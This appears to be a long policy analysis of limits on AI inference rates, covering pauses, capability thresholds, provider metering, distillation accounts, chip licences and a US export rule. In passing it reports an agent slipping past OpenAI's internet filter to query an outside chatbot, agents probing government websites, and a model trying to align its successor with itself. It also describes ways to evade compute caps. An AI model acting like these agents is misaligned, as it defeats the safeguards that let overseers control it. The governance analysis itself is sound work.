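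Inference scaling weakens rules that delay the use of a new model, because an older model with a larger token budget can do some of the same work. A company waiting for its newest model to become eligible could spend heavily on running the previous one. A rate cap on AI research alone would reduce this substitution without affecting customers, but it would have to be well below 10^20 FLOP/s to constrain groups of agents as large as those of 2026.

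### Limits on capability

In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In his second, he considers whether the law should limit the computation that companies devote to capabilities, or let the authorities block the training or deployment of models that reach a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety. UA.News reports that he prefers the latter.

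A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a loose reply, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI proposes measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

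Perplexity is a poor guide to what a model can do with more inference. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the measure does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. A model's perplexity stays the same whether a user gives the model 2.5 million or 50 million tokens for a task. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which could include tests with large inference budgets. The statement does not specify who would verify the results or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

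Even a good capability test would measure a model on its own, but a model just below the threshold could run as a million cooperating copies. Neither of the November proposals limits inference itself, so neither addresses how fast models run or how many copies run at once, as a rate cap would.

The AI Futures Project's preferred regime would limit risk directly, rather than capability. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might allow no more than 1% a month. A company that caught a model trying to align its successor with itself would then have a strong reason to withdraw the model, whereas under a rate cap it could legally keep the model running. But the regime would depend on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use unfavourable ones against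 companies.

### Stopping inference or training altogether

OpenAI has already stopped some inference for safety reasons. In September 2026 the Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The news agency linked the pause to an incident on 20 September in which an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

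Tools let a model act, for example by running programs or visiting websites. A ban on tool use would stop all agents, even slow ones, but would still let a model write text at any speed. Inspectors would need to know what the model is connected to, which is much simpler than measuring its operations. A temporary ban would suit a company that has just lost control of an agent better than a rate cap would, but a permanent ban would prevent most of what agents are meant to do.

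OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. In a statement on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote about the pause in the past tense and said it came "at a real competitive cost". They mentioned training and evaluation but not inference, and gave no end date for the pause and no figure for its cost.

Some critics of the companies want a much longer stop. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek a deal with China. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and believes companies can build it safely.

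The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted such a deal, a treaty that treats linked chips as a single cluster. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, while keeping current AI applications available. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

Under a ban on training, developers could still substitute inference for training, as Ord describes. In the earlier example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which the ban would allow, made up for several hundred times as much training by spending 2 × 10^18 FLOP on each answer. Sixteen H100s, the most that someone can link without coming under the draft treaty, could produce such an answer in about two minutes at full speed if the work ran in parallel. Aguirre's rate cap would not prevent this, because it allows fifty such answers a second. To prevent it, MIRI's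 ban would need to include a far lower limit on inference, and the authorities would have to enforce that limit on very small clusters.

How much immediate disruption a training ban would cause depends on whether inspectors can tell training from inference. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready and that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres. The AI Futures Project expects that, without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. Customers would then lose their service under a rule meant only to restrict training.

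### What each limit restrains

| Limit | Restrains | Leaves free | Inspectors must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cap on each connected system | Bursts of work and large groups of cooperating agents | Slow work of any size | Operations per second, and which agents work together |
| Rate cap on each provider | The total AI service one company can supply | The same work spread over several companies; training | Operations per second across the company |
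| Inference budget for each task | Heavy spending on one hard problem | Fast work on many small problems | Where each task begins and what it builds on |
| 70% of computation for outside customers | Research and training inside AI companies | Whatever customers do | Which jobs serve customers, and whether the results return to training |
| Nine-month wait before use in AI research | Use of the newest models to build their successors | All other inference, and research with older models | The age of each model and the purpose of its work |
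| Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP | New large models | Running existing models | What nearly every large cluster is doing |
| Capability thresholds | Training or release of models above a given level | Any amount of inference below it | Test results for unreleased models |

Of these limits, only the rate cap on connected systems directly restricts how much one group of agents can do before people react. The share rule and the training ban are more direct ways to slow the development of more capable models, and the task budget is a more direct way to limit extra inference on a few dangerous questions.

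The rate cap's burden on inspectors is less unusual than the last column suggests. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even a waiting period, which doesn't specify an amount of computation, therefore requires an account of all the company's chips. A rate cap requires the same account, plus a meter and a definition of a connected system.

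### The case for spreading existing AI

People who want the benefits of AI to spread quickly have reason to object to any limit on inference. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warns against slowing AI without good reason because more advanced systems could bring faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. It accepts that the balance would change if companies largely automated AI research and this created serious risks. Policymakers should therefore specify in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds based on careful analysis.

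IFP would encourage companies that crossed a threshold to move resources to other uses, including inference and the development of new applications. A provider-wide rate cap would obstruct this, because a provider that had already reached its limit could not use chips withdrawn from AI research to serve more hospitals or small businesses. The cap would also apply whether or not anyone had found a serious risk, whereas IFP wants restrictions to depend on such a finding.

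Another objection is that customers might turn to Chinese models if American companies had to ration theirs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if its laboratories could not learn from American ones. It concludes that restricting American companies' computation would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because each further step in capability takes several times as much computation. It also argues that Chinese companies would probably not gain all the revenue that American ones lost. However, its main scenarios concern research inputs and delayed releases, and a cap on serving customers would give those customers a more immediate reason to switch.

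A cap on connected systems answers much of this objection, because a provider could keep adding customers without limit. The remaining dispute is about projects like the drug company's search. If the cap is low enough to give supervisors time to follow thousands of agents, patients may have to wait years for a result that the chips could have produced in a day.

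## Could the companies that serve models meter and enforce the cap?

Companies that sell access to AI models already measure how much each customer uses and refuse requests above a limit. They do this to bill accurately and ration scarce chips, but a government could require them to do the same to enforce a rate cap. Using these existing systems would be much cheaper than building new ones, but the government would have to rely on the companies' own figures, including those for their internal use.

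### What providers already count

When a customer's program sends a request, the provider returns a usage record with the answer. Ansari compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published about their services by 22 May 2026 and found that all four provide such records. The records give the number of input and output tokens, and separately list two kinds of token that are easy to miscount.

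OpenAI shows customers only a summary of a model's hidden reasoning but charges for all of it, so its records include the number of reasoning tokens. Customers have to take that number on trust. For cached input, Anthropic's records show how many tokens were written to the cache and how many were read from it.

Suppose an agent sends a model 100,000 tokens of cached notes and 5,000 tokens of new material, and the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. Someone who saw only the answer would count 500 tokens, but the usage record shows that the model processed 7,500 new tokens, fifteen times as many. The record lists the cached notes separately, so nobody mistakes them for new processing.

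### From tokens to FLOP

To estimate FLOP from this record, a regulator would start with the 2-FLOP rule. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, the 7,500 new tokens take about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP.

Attention, which the cache does not remove, adds about 2 × 10^15 FLOP at the 2.6 million FLOP per preceding token of the 70-billion-parameter example, nearly three times the first figure. Some newer designs use much less compute for attention, so the regulator would need to know the model's design as well as its size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish how many active parameters their leading models have.

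Some computation never appears on the bill. Many providers speed up text generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks all at once. If the large model checks five tokens for every three it keeps, it does two-thirds more work than the token count reflects, and the small model's work is additional. Ansari considered covering the metering of such drafts in the study but dropped it because none of the providers offered it and at most one academic source discussed it. Providers also run safety classifiers and programs that shorten long conversations to fit the model's context window.

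Finally, the regulator would divide the total by the time taken, which the provider can read from its logs. Anyone inside the company could do this arithmetic easily, but an outsider would need the model's design, a list of the hidden calls, and the amount of inference the company's own staff use, which customer records don't show.

Many large models contain blocks of parameters called "experts" and route each token through only a few of them. A log of which experts ran would help confirm the number of active parameters. Ansari notes that the software generates this information every time such a model runs, but that no provider in the study makes it available.

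### Refusing requests above a limit

Providers set rate limits on the programming interface (API) through which customers send requests. In the documents that Ansari collected, a new Anthropic customer could make 50 requests and send 30,000 input tokens a minute, with higher token limits for some models. On the top published tier, the limits were 4,000 requests, up to 10 million input tokens and up to 800,000 output tokens a minute.

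Ten million tokens a minute is about 167,000 a second. Assuming the model has 49 billion active parameters, processing them would take 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a six-thousandth of Aguirre's cap of 10^20. Using the full output limit as well would add less than a tenth to the compute. With a model ten times as large, the customer would still use only about a six-hundredth of the cap.

Anthropic also limits monthly spending, to $200,000 on the top tier. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable, one of the company's most capable models. At that price, a customer generating 800,000 tokens a minute would reach the monthly limit in three and a half days. The token limit restrains bursts and the spending limit restrains the total, so they complement each other much as Aguirre's two caps do.

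Anthropic enforces its token limits with a token bucket. The customer's allowance refills at a steady rate, and each request uses some of it. When too little is left, Anthropic refuses the request. All four providers return a standard error when this happens, and the customer's program can try again later. The refusal delays the work without cancelling it, which is also the purpose of a rate cap.

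A provider could run the same procedure in FLOP. For a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s averaged over ten minutes, the bucket would hold 6 × 10^22 FLOP and refill at 10^20 a second. But an idle system could use the full bucket and then the refill as it arrived, for a total of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in ten minutes, twice what the cap allows. To enforce the cap over every ten-minute period, the provider would have to log computation as it happened and add up the last ten minutes before accepting a request. It would also have to reserve enough computation for the longest answer the request permitted, because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be.

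A company can already enforce one limit across several sites. Anthropic lets customers choose whether their requests stay in the United States or may go anywhere, and it counts both kinds of request against the same allowance. Separate companies do not share an allowance in this way. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and Amazon sets its own quotas. To apply a single limit to a customer across all three services, the companies would have to exchange usage records continuously.

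### Many accounts, one user

A limit on each account does not cap an organisation's total use if it can open more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an idea of how much an organisation could use this way. The company accuses several Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, by collecting its answers on a huge scale and training their own models on them.

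| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November, puts the total at nearly 200 million.

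The attributions are Anthropic's own. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation, and credited changes to the model's architecture. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately responded to a request for comment in November, according to The Business Times. Exame writes that American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, made a similar accusation two days before Anthropic's report. The agencies named six Chinese developers, including every company in the table except Xiaomi.

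Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak of the Alibaba campaign, spread across more than 3,500 accounts. The average account made about 860 a day, or one every 100 seconds. That is little more than 1% of the lowest request limit, which allows new customers 50 requests a minute. Cutting that limit to five a minute would hardly have affected the campaign. To halve its traffic, Anthropic would have had to restrict every account to about one request every 200 seconds, which would make the service useless to most honest customers.

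If each exchange took 10,000 tokens on a model with 49 billion active parameters, the average account ran at about 10^13 FLOP/s, the rate of a single busy agent, and all the accounts together ran at about 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Under a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s that treated the campaign as one system, the campaign would have run at more than three times the limit, even though the average account ran at about a thousandth of it.

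Providers can respond by working out which accounts belong together. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, and may require proof of identity. A cap on connected systems would need this kind of grouping. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three developers. By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data collected in this way by around 90 to 99%.

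That estimate comes from the company itself, and a company can't easily measure activity it has failed to detect. But The Business Times provides some support for it. Its unnamed sources say that safeguards against distillation have slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. One also says that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI has become harder to get.

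A rate cap would also require much faster detection. Anthropic could add up three months of exchanges afterward, but a regulator enforcing a ten-minute average would need to know within minutes which accounts formed one system. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

Splitting use across accounts is a serious threat to a low cap but almost irrelevant at Aguirre's level of 10^20 FLOP/s. At that rate, the 49-billion-parameter model would process about a billion tokens a second. Even at $1 per million tokens, a fiftieth of the price of Fable's output, that would cost $88 million a day. Hardly anyone could pay this, and the provider would notice, so the most likely offenders are companies with their own chips. At 10^16 FLOP/s, the same price comes to less than $9,000 a day, which many organisations could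 afford and could spread over a few hundred accounts.

### The company's own use

Customer limits do not restrain the company that sets them, and the connected systems likely to come closest to the cap are ones that companies run for themselves. OpenAI's 1,200 agents in July and Anthropic's 30,000 in August were both working for the companies that ran them, as are the copies of a model that write attempts during reinforcement learning.

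It would also miss much of the service to the public. According to Alphabet's figures, outside developers sent Google roughly 23 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter of 2026, when all its products together processed about 74 billion. Most of the other two-thirds came from Google's own products, which don't need a customer account.

Metering internal use should not be technically difficult. The law could require staff to send their requests through the same gateway as customers, with a separate account for each project. Anthropic's monitoring system already analyses agents' decisions on its main internal platform, so the company can evidently observe much of this activity. In reinforcement learning, the training program already receives all of the model's attempts and could record their lengths.

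When a company sells access to its model, customers have their own copy of the figures in their invoices and can compare them with the company's report. When a company uses its own model, there may be no invoice, and the staff who keep the records work for the company that the cap restrains.

The law is also undeveloped here. Ansari cites a 2025 analysis by Matteo Pistillo, which concludes that the EU AI Act covers AI systems used inside the companies that made them, with only narrow exceptions. But Ansari adds that nobody has properly worked out what the Act's duties would require for inference.

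### How ready are the tools?

Ansari's study, published in September 2026, is the broadest assessment of whether regulators could use the tools that providers have. It covers twenty mechanisms. Six monitor what a system is doing, seven verify that such reports are true, and seven restrict the system. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale:

- currently deployable, if a major provider already uses the commercial technology it needs
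- near-term, if the technology exists and needs two or three years of integration or expansion
- requires research and development, if key parts are missing and might take five to ten years
- speculative, if it exists only as an academic idea.

Fifteen mechanisms were rated deployable. Besides token counts and rate limits, these include checking customers' identities, recording which region served a request, filtering outputs, controlling what agents may do and suspending a customer's access. Two were rated near-term, two needed research, and one, measuring the energy behind each request, was rated speculative.

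The rating "deployable" means only that the commercial component exists, whether or not it would resist cheating. A token counter built for billing gets this rating even if the company could alter the counts before sending them to a regulator.

Ansari separately examined how well each mechanism would resist cheating by opponents with different roles and resources. For a rate cap, the most important role is that of the deployer, the organisation that runs the model. The ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to a cap are as follows.

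| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a deployer with few resources | With moderate resources | With a state's resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request | Deployable | Inadequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Counting cached and reasoning tokens | Deployable | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |
| API rate limits | Deployable | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Trusted enclaves | Near-term | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
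| Zero-knowledge proofs | Requires research | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Certificate for each output | Requires research | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |

Both kinds of token counting work much better against users, whom they were built to charge. Ansari rates them adequate against users with any level of resources.

Seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against a highly capable state that runs models itself. The other three (rate limits, enclaves and the cryptographic signing of agents' tool calls) offer partial protection. Such a state can use its own computers, where no provider meters its use. Ansari counts rate limits as partial protection because a deployer would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That reasoning seems weak for a rate cap, since a state with enough chips does not need the platform, and a company that owns the platform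 can raise its own limit.

Some of the other ratings are puzzling. Token counting is rated worse against a deployer with few resources than against one with more, though one would expect the weaker deployer to be easier to catch. Ansari alone assigned the ratings for resistance to cheating.

A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing with the first rater on five and being one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when weighted to penalise large disagreements more heavily. Unweighted, it was 0.53, which is only moderate. With seven mechanisms, changing one rating moves the weighted figure by about 0.13, so neither number is very informative.

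The evidence from providers is also limited. Ansari used keyword searches to confirm that each feature appeared in the documents, but did not read them all in full, and the material on Amazon came from a single guide of about 4,800 pages. This is enough to establish that providers count tokens and set limits, which they advertise, but not that the counts are accurate.

### Proving that a count is true

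Three of the mechanisms in the table could give an outsider evidence that does not depend entirely on the provider's word.

A trusted enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that can produce a signed statement identifying the program it is running. If the metering program ran inside one, a regulator could confirm that nobody had altered it. Google and Amazon sell enclaves, and Nvidia builds similar protection into the H100 and B200. But Ansari found that none of the four providers offered this protection to customers who use their models through an API, which Ansari attributes to product decisions rather than a lack of technology.

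A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the model's weights or the input. Researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models, but Ansari estimates that for the largest models the extra time and computation would be orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable.

A certificate for each output would tie the output to its input, the weights and the enclave that ran them. This is the closest thing in the study to the cryptographically attested total that Aguirre wants attached to every output. Ansari estimates that it is five to ten years away, and the certificates in the study do not include a FLOP count, which would have to be added.

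All three can show that a reported computation took place, but not that no other did. If a company made ten attempts at an answer and certified only the one it kept, the certificate would be genuine, but the reported total would be a tenth of the actual computation. Likewise, an enclave on one chip provides no information about the chip beside it.

Someone independent also has to check the evidence. Ansari considers enclaves, proofs and certificates unworkable under pure industry self-regulation, where the companies would be certifying themselves. Under an agreement between countries, enclaves become one of the main tools, since the countries could set up a body they all trusted.

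### What an auditor could check

Customers complain if a provider counts too many tokens, but under a cap the provider would gain from reporting too few, and no customer would object. The law could require the provider to report from the same ledger it uses for billing. The provider could then hide tokens from the regulator only by not charging for them or by keeping a second ledger, which an auditor could look for by comparing the report with a sample of customers' invoices.

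The auditor would next need a reliable figure for the FLOP behind each token. The provider could run a known batch of requests on a separate group of chips while the auditor counted the operations, including drafts, discarded attempts and safety checks. The result could stay confidential to hide the model's size. The auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model or the software that runs it. Each mode of the product would need its own test, because a provider could make ten attempts at each request in a premium mode and bill for only one.

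Checking whether several accounts formed one system is harder, because the auditor might have to read what they sent. OpenAI deletes its standard monitoring logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them longer, and it allows some customers to keep their content out of the logs entirely, so the evidence might be gone by the time an auditor suspected a connection. But keeping the logs longer would create a record of what millions of people ask, and Ansari writes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

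To check internal use, the auditor could compare the company's records with what its chips can do. Suppose a company's chips perform 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in practice. If its records show 10^20 for customers, 3 × 10^20 for training and 0.5 × 10^20 for staff, another 0.5 × 10^20 is unaccounted for. This check could expose a very large secret project, but it is too imprecise to enforce the cap. The auditor would probably estimate the total from the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed they usually reach. If that share were really 37.5% and the auditor assumed 30%, the estimate would be too low by 10^20 FLOP/s, which is as much as Aguirre's entire cap.

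The comparison would not work with a lower cap. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the auditor would be looking for a discrepancy of one part in 5,000 of the company's computation, which only a meter on the chips themselves could detect.

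## Could chips and data centres enforce the cap without trusting the provider?

A meter built into a chip would count every operation, including those a provider left out of its records. Aguirre relies heavily on hardware controls for this reason. A company or country that wanted to exceed the cap would have to defeat the chip itself, which is harder than changing software. Phones already have similar protection. For example, Apple can remotely lock one that its owner reports lost or stolen.

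### What each control could hold down

Aguirre's list of controls for AI chips includes a metered licence, which lets a chip work only while it has some allowance left. In one design, the chip generates a random number and sends it to a "governor", the organisation that issues permissions. The governor signs a licence containing that number, so nobody can use the same licence twice. The chip checks the signature against a key in its read-only memory, adds the licensed amount to its allowance, and subtracts from it as it computes.

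A licence of this kind limits the amount of computation, so the governor has to time the renewals to limit the rate. An H100 at full speed performs about 6 × 10^17 FLOP in ten minutes. If the governor sends it a licence for a tenth of that every ten minutes, the chip averages a tenth of its full speed. But an operator that saved up a day's licences could then run the chip at full speed for 2.4 hours. To prevent this, each licence needs an expiry time, and the chip needs a clock that the operator cannot change.

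Aguirre's second control is a speed limit on the model, and he says little about how it would work. Slowing each chip would not be enough, because an operator could use twice as many chips at half the speed. He suggests setting the speed limit through a third control, a list of the other chips each chip may communicate with. A group of 101,000 H100s that can communicate only with one another cannot exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, whatever its operator does, and a group of 101 cannot exceed 10^17. This method doesn't require anyone to count operations. In practice the group would run well below its limit, since chips serving users may reach only 30% of their rated speed.

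Connection lists work better for limiting training than for limiting inference. Aguirre notes that training a large model currently takes very fast links between chips, so cutting those links stops the training. But agents can cooperate by sending each other text, and any chip that serves users must be able to send text out. Twelve closed groups of chips could therefore run a hundred agents each, and all 1,200 could still work on one project by email.

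The fourth control, a location check, measures how long a chip takes to return a signed message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without copying its secret key. The check would help a regulator notice that chips had left the country they were licensed for. It does not limit the chips' speed, and it is too imprecise to show whether two chips are in the same building.

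### Who would be the governor?

Under Aguirre's plan, fast-linked clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need the governor's regular permission to keep computing. If the governor refused, or the connection failed, the cluster would stop once its allowance ran out. Short licences would give the governor tighter control, but with them a brief network fault could interrupt a hospital's service.

By default, the governor would be the company that sells the chips. A government would then have to trust the chip maker, and whoever could put pressure on it, instead of the AI provider. Few countries would want an American company to be able to switch off their data centres. To avoid this, Aguirre proposes requiring signatures from several governors, for example any three out of five. No single government could then shut down another's clusters, or keep its own running without support from others.

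He also wants the governor to receive only measurements from the hardware, without access to data or models. This protects customers' privacy, but the governor can then limit a cluster but not a connected system of agents, because operation counts do not show which agents are working together.

### How close is the hardware?

Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the capabilities needed for a first version. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is less optimistic. The study came out in April, five months before the one on providers' tools, and also rates twenty mechanisms. Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, including meters on chips and built-in enforcement, are the least mature. The ratings for monitoring are as follows.

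| Mechanism | Readiness | Use for a rate cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and hardware records | Deployable | Show each customer's chips and hours, but miss companies' own data centres |
| Classifying work by chip activity | Deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if it may cheat | Separates AI training from other computing |
| Checking customers' identities | Near-term | Helps to group accounts, but customers can spread work over several providers |
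| Monitoring power use | Deployable for rough estimates; near-term for identifying AI | Reveals large sites, but not what they are running |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research | Measures the rate directly |

Aguirre and Ansari partly have different standards of security in mind. An H100 already has counters for its operations and the data it exchanges with other chips, and a chip maker could add a limit set by a licence. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an operator can access them through the firmware, the chip's built-in software. Ansari considers them good enough for domestic rules that providers are willing to follow, but too weak against anyone determined to cheat.

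The two stronger designs would need new hardware. One would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop essential circuits on its own. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100 but would be physically exposed. The other design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure and pass all the chip's data through it. That processor would be easier to protect, but the design's security would depend entirely on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

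Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If the firms started at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more hopeful about one version of the sealed processor, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips. They still expected most of the mechanisms they reviewed to need years of research.

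No enclosure will keep out a determined state forever, so Ansari proposes only that tampering should leave evidence inspectors could find later, a standard similar to the one nuclear inspectors use. This standard suits a rate cap less well than a limit on stockpiles, because a burst of computation may last ten minutes and inspectors may not return for months. They could not stop the burst, though the fear of discovery might deter a company from attempting it.

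### What inspectors could do without new chips

Some of the checks could start at once. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. Each site could keep a register of the jobs its chips had run, and inspectors could rerun some of them on computers that both sides trusted. The site would then have to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours were too few for it to have broken the rules.

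This reasoning works much better for a limit on total compute than for a limit on its rate. The company in the earlier example has chips that can perform 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in practice, or about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a month. If inspectors can account for 99% of that, the remaining 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP is far too little for a secret training run of 10^27 FLOP, but enough for about a hundred ten-minute bursts at twice the rate cap. To rule those out, inspectors would need a minute-by-minute record of when each chip was working.

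### Telling training from inference

If the cap covered only inference, a company could evade it by labelling inference as training. Inspectors would need a way to tell the two apart, preferably without reading the company's code.

In the best result Ansari reports, classifiers used power use, network traffic and how busy the chips were to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. They were distinguishing training from other computing, which is easier than distinguishing it from inference. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart expect power readings and similar outside measurements to work poorly against a state that is trying to cheat, but they expect inspectors to do better with temporary access to the code.

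Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. Chips usually spend most of that process generating attempts at tasks, which involves the same operations as answering customers. A chip that only generates attempts is therefore running inference, even though the purpose is training. Heavy traffic between chips is not a reliable sign of training either, because a model too large for one chip has to be split among several even to answer a question.

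Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea is to make training impossible on certain chips, so that inspectors don't have to recognise it. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. Suppose these are H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model at 30% of their rated speed. They would generate about 270,000 tokens a second, which could be sent as plain text over a connection of only about 9 megabits per second. Training a model jointly with other groups would require exchanging the adjustments calculated for all 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, one exchange would take more than three hours over a 100-megabit-per-second line, and large training runs normally need one every few seconds or minutes.

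But this restricts the wrong thing for a cap on inference. Each group of 128 chips can still generate text as fast as before. About 790 such groups have a combined rated speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, and the agents running on them could cooperate over the slow lines. The groups could also take part in reinforcement learning by sending out their attempts as text, although they would receive a full set of new weights only about seven times a day. Compression would raise that number, and Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training will weaken this kind of control.

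A cap on all AI computation would remove the need to tell training from inference. It would also stop a company from switching chips left idle by an inference cap to training. Inspectors would still have to distinguish AI from other work, such as weather simulation. That is closer to what the classifiers can do, though their 95% accuracy does not cover inference. The cap would also slow training. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than 300 years, so a legislature that wanted a low cap on groups of agents could not apply the same limit to training without banning large training runs.

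### Limiting a data centre's capacity

Limiting a data centre's total computing power is much easier than limiting the rate of one system inside it. An inspector only has to count the chips and look up their rated speed, and the law needs no averaging period or definition of an output.

But the limit would then apply to each building rather than to each AI system. It would restrict unrelated customers who share a large site, while a company with ten sites of 100,000 H100s each could run one system across them at nearly ten times the cap.

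The mismatch gets worse as the cap gets lower. If a legislature wanted to limit each connected system to 10^17 FLOP/s but applied the limit to whole data centres instead, no data centre could have more than 101 H100s. That would abolish large data centres, even though one with 200,000 H100s could house 2,000 separate systems that each obeyed the cap.

Counting the total capacity each customer can use across all sites avoids some of these problems. A US export rule now does roughly this for one group of customers.

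### The export rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but Sheppard explains that they could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule on this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau wants to keep them from computing power that they could use for "training or running" advanced models, so the rule is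 aimed at inference as much as training.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP, or Total Processing Performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,840 TPP, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 16-bit precision, that is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 1/130 of Aguirre's cap.

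The gap is smaller when the chips use shorter numbers. About 330 B200s also reach 12,000,000 TPP, and they perform 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, which is 1/33 of the cap.

The threshold is low compared with Aguirre's cap but high compared with the groups of agents seen in 2026. At 30% of their rated speed, 750 H100s could run about 23,000 agents using the 49-billion-parameter model. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to run a group nearly twenty times as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face, without its supplier needing a licence under this part of the rule. Above the threshold, the rule requires a licence rather than banning the rental, and the bureau will decide each application case by case.

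### How the bureau enforces it

The rule is enforced through paperwork along the supply chain, not by the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

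The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That would cover a cloud company that split a customer's work between two of its own sites. It is less clear whether it would cover a customer who rented 700 H100s from each of 145 unrelated companies, enough in total to reach 10^20 FLOP/s, and had the agents running on them exchange text.

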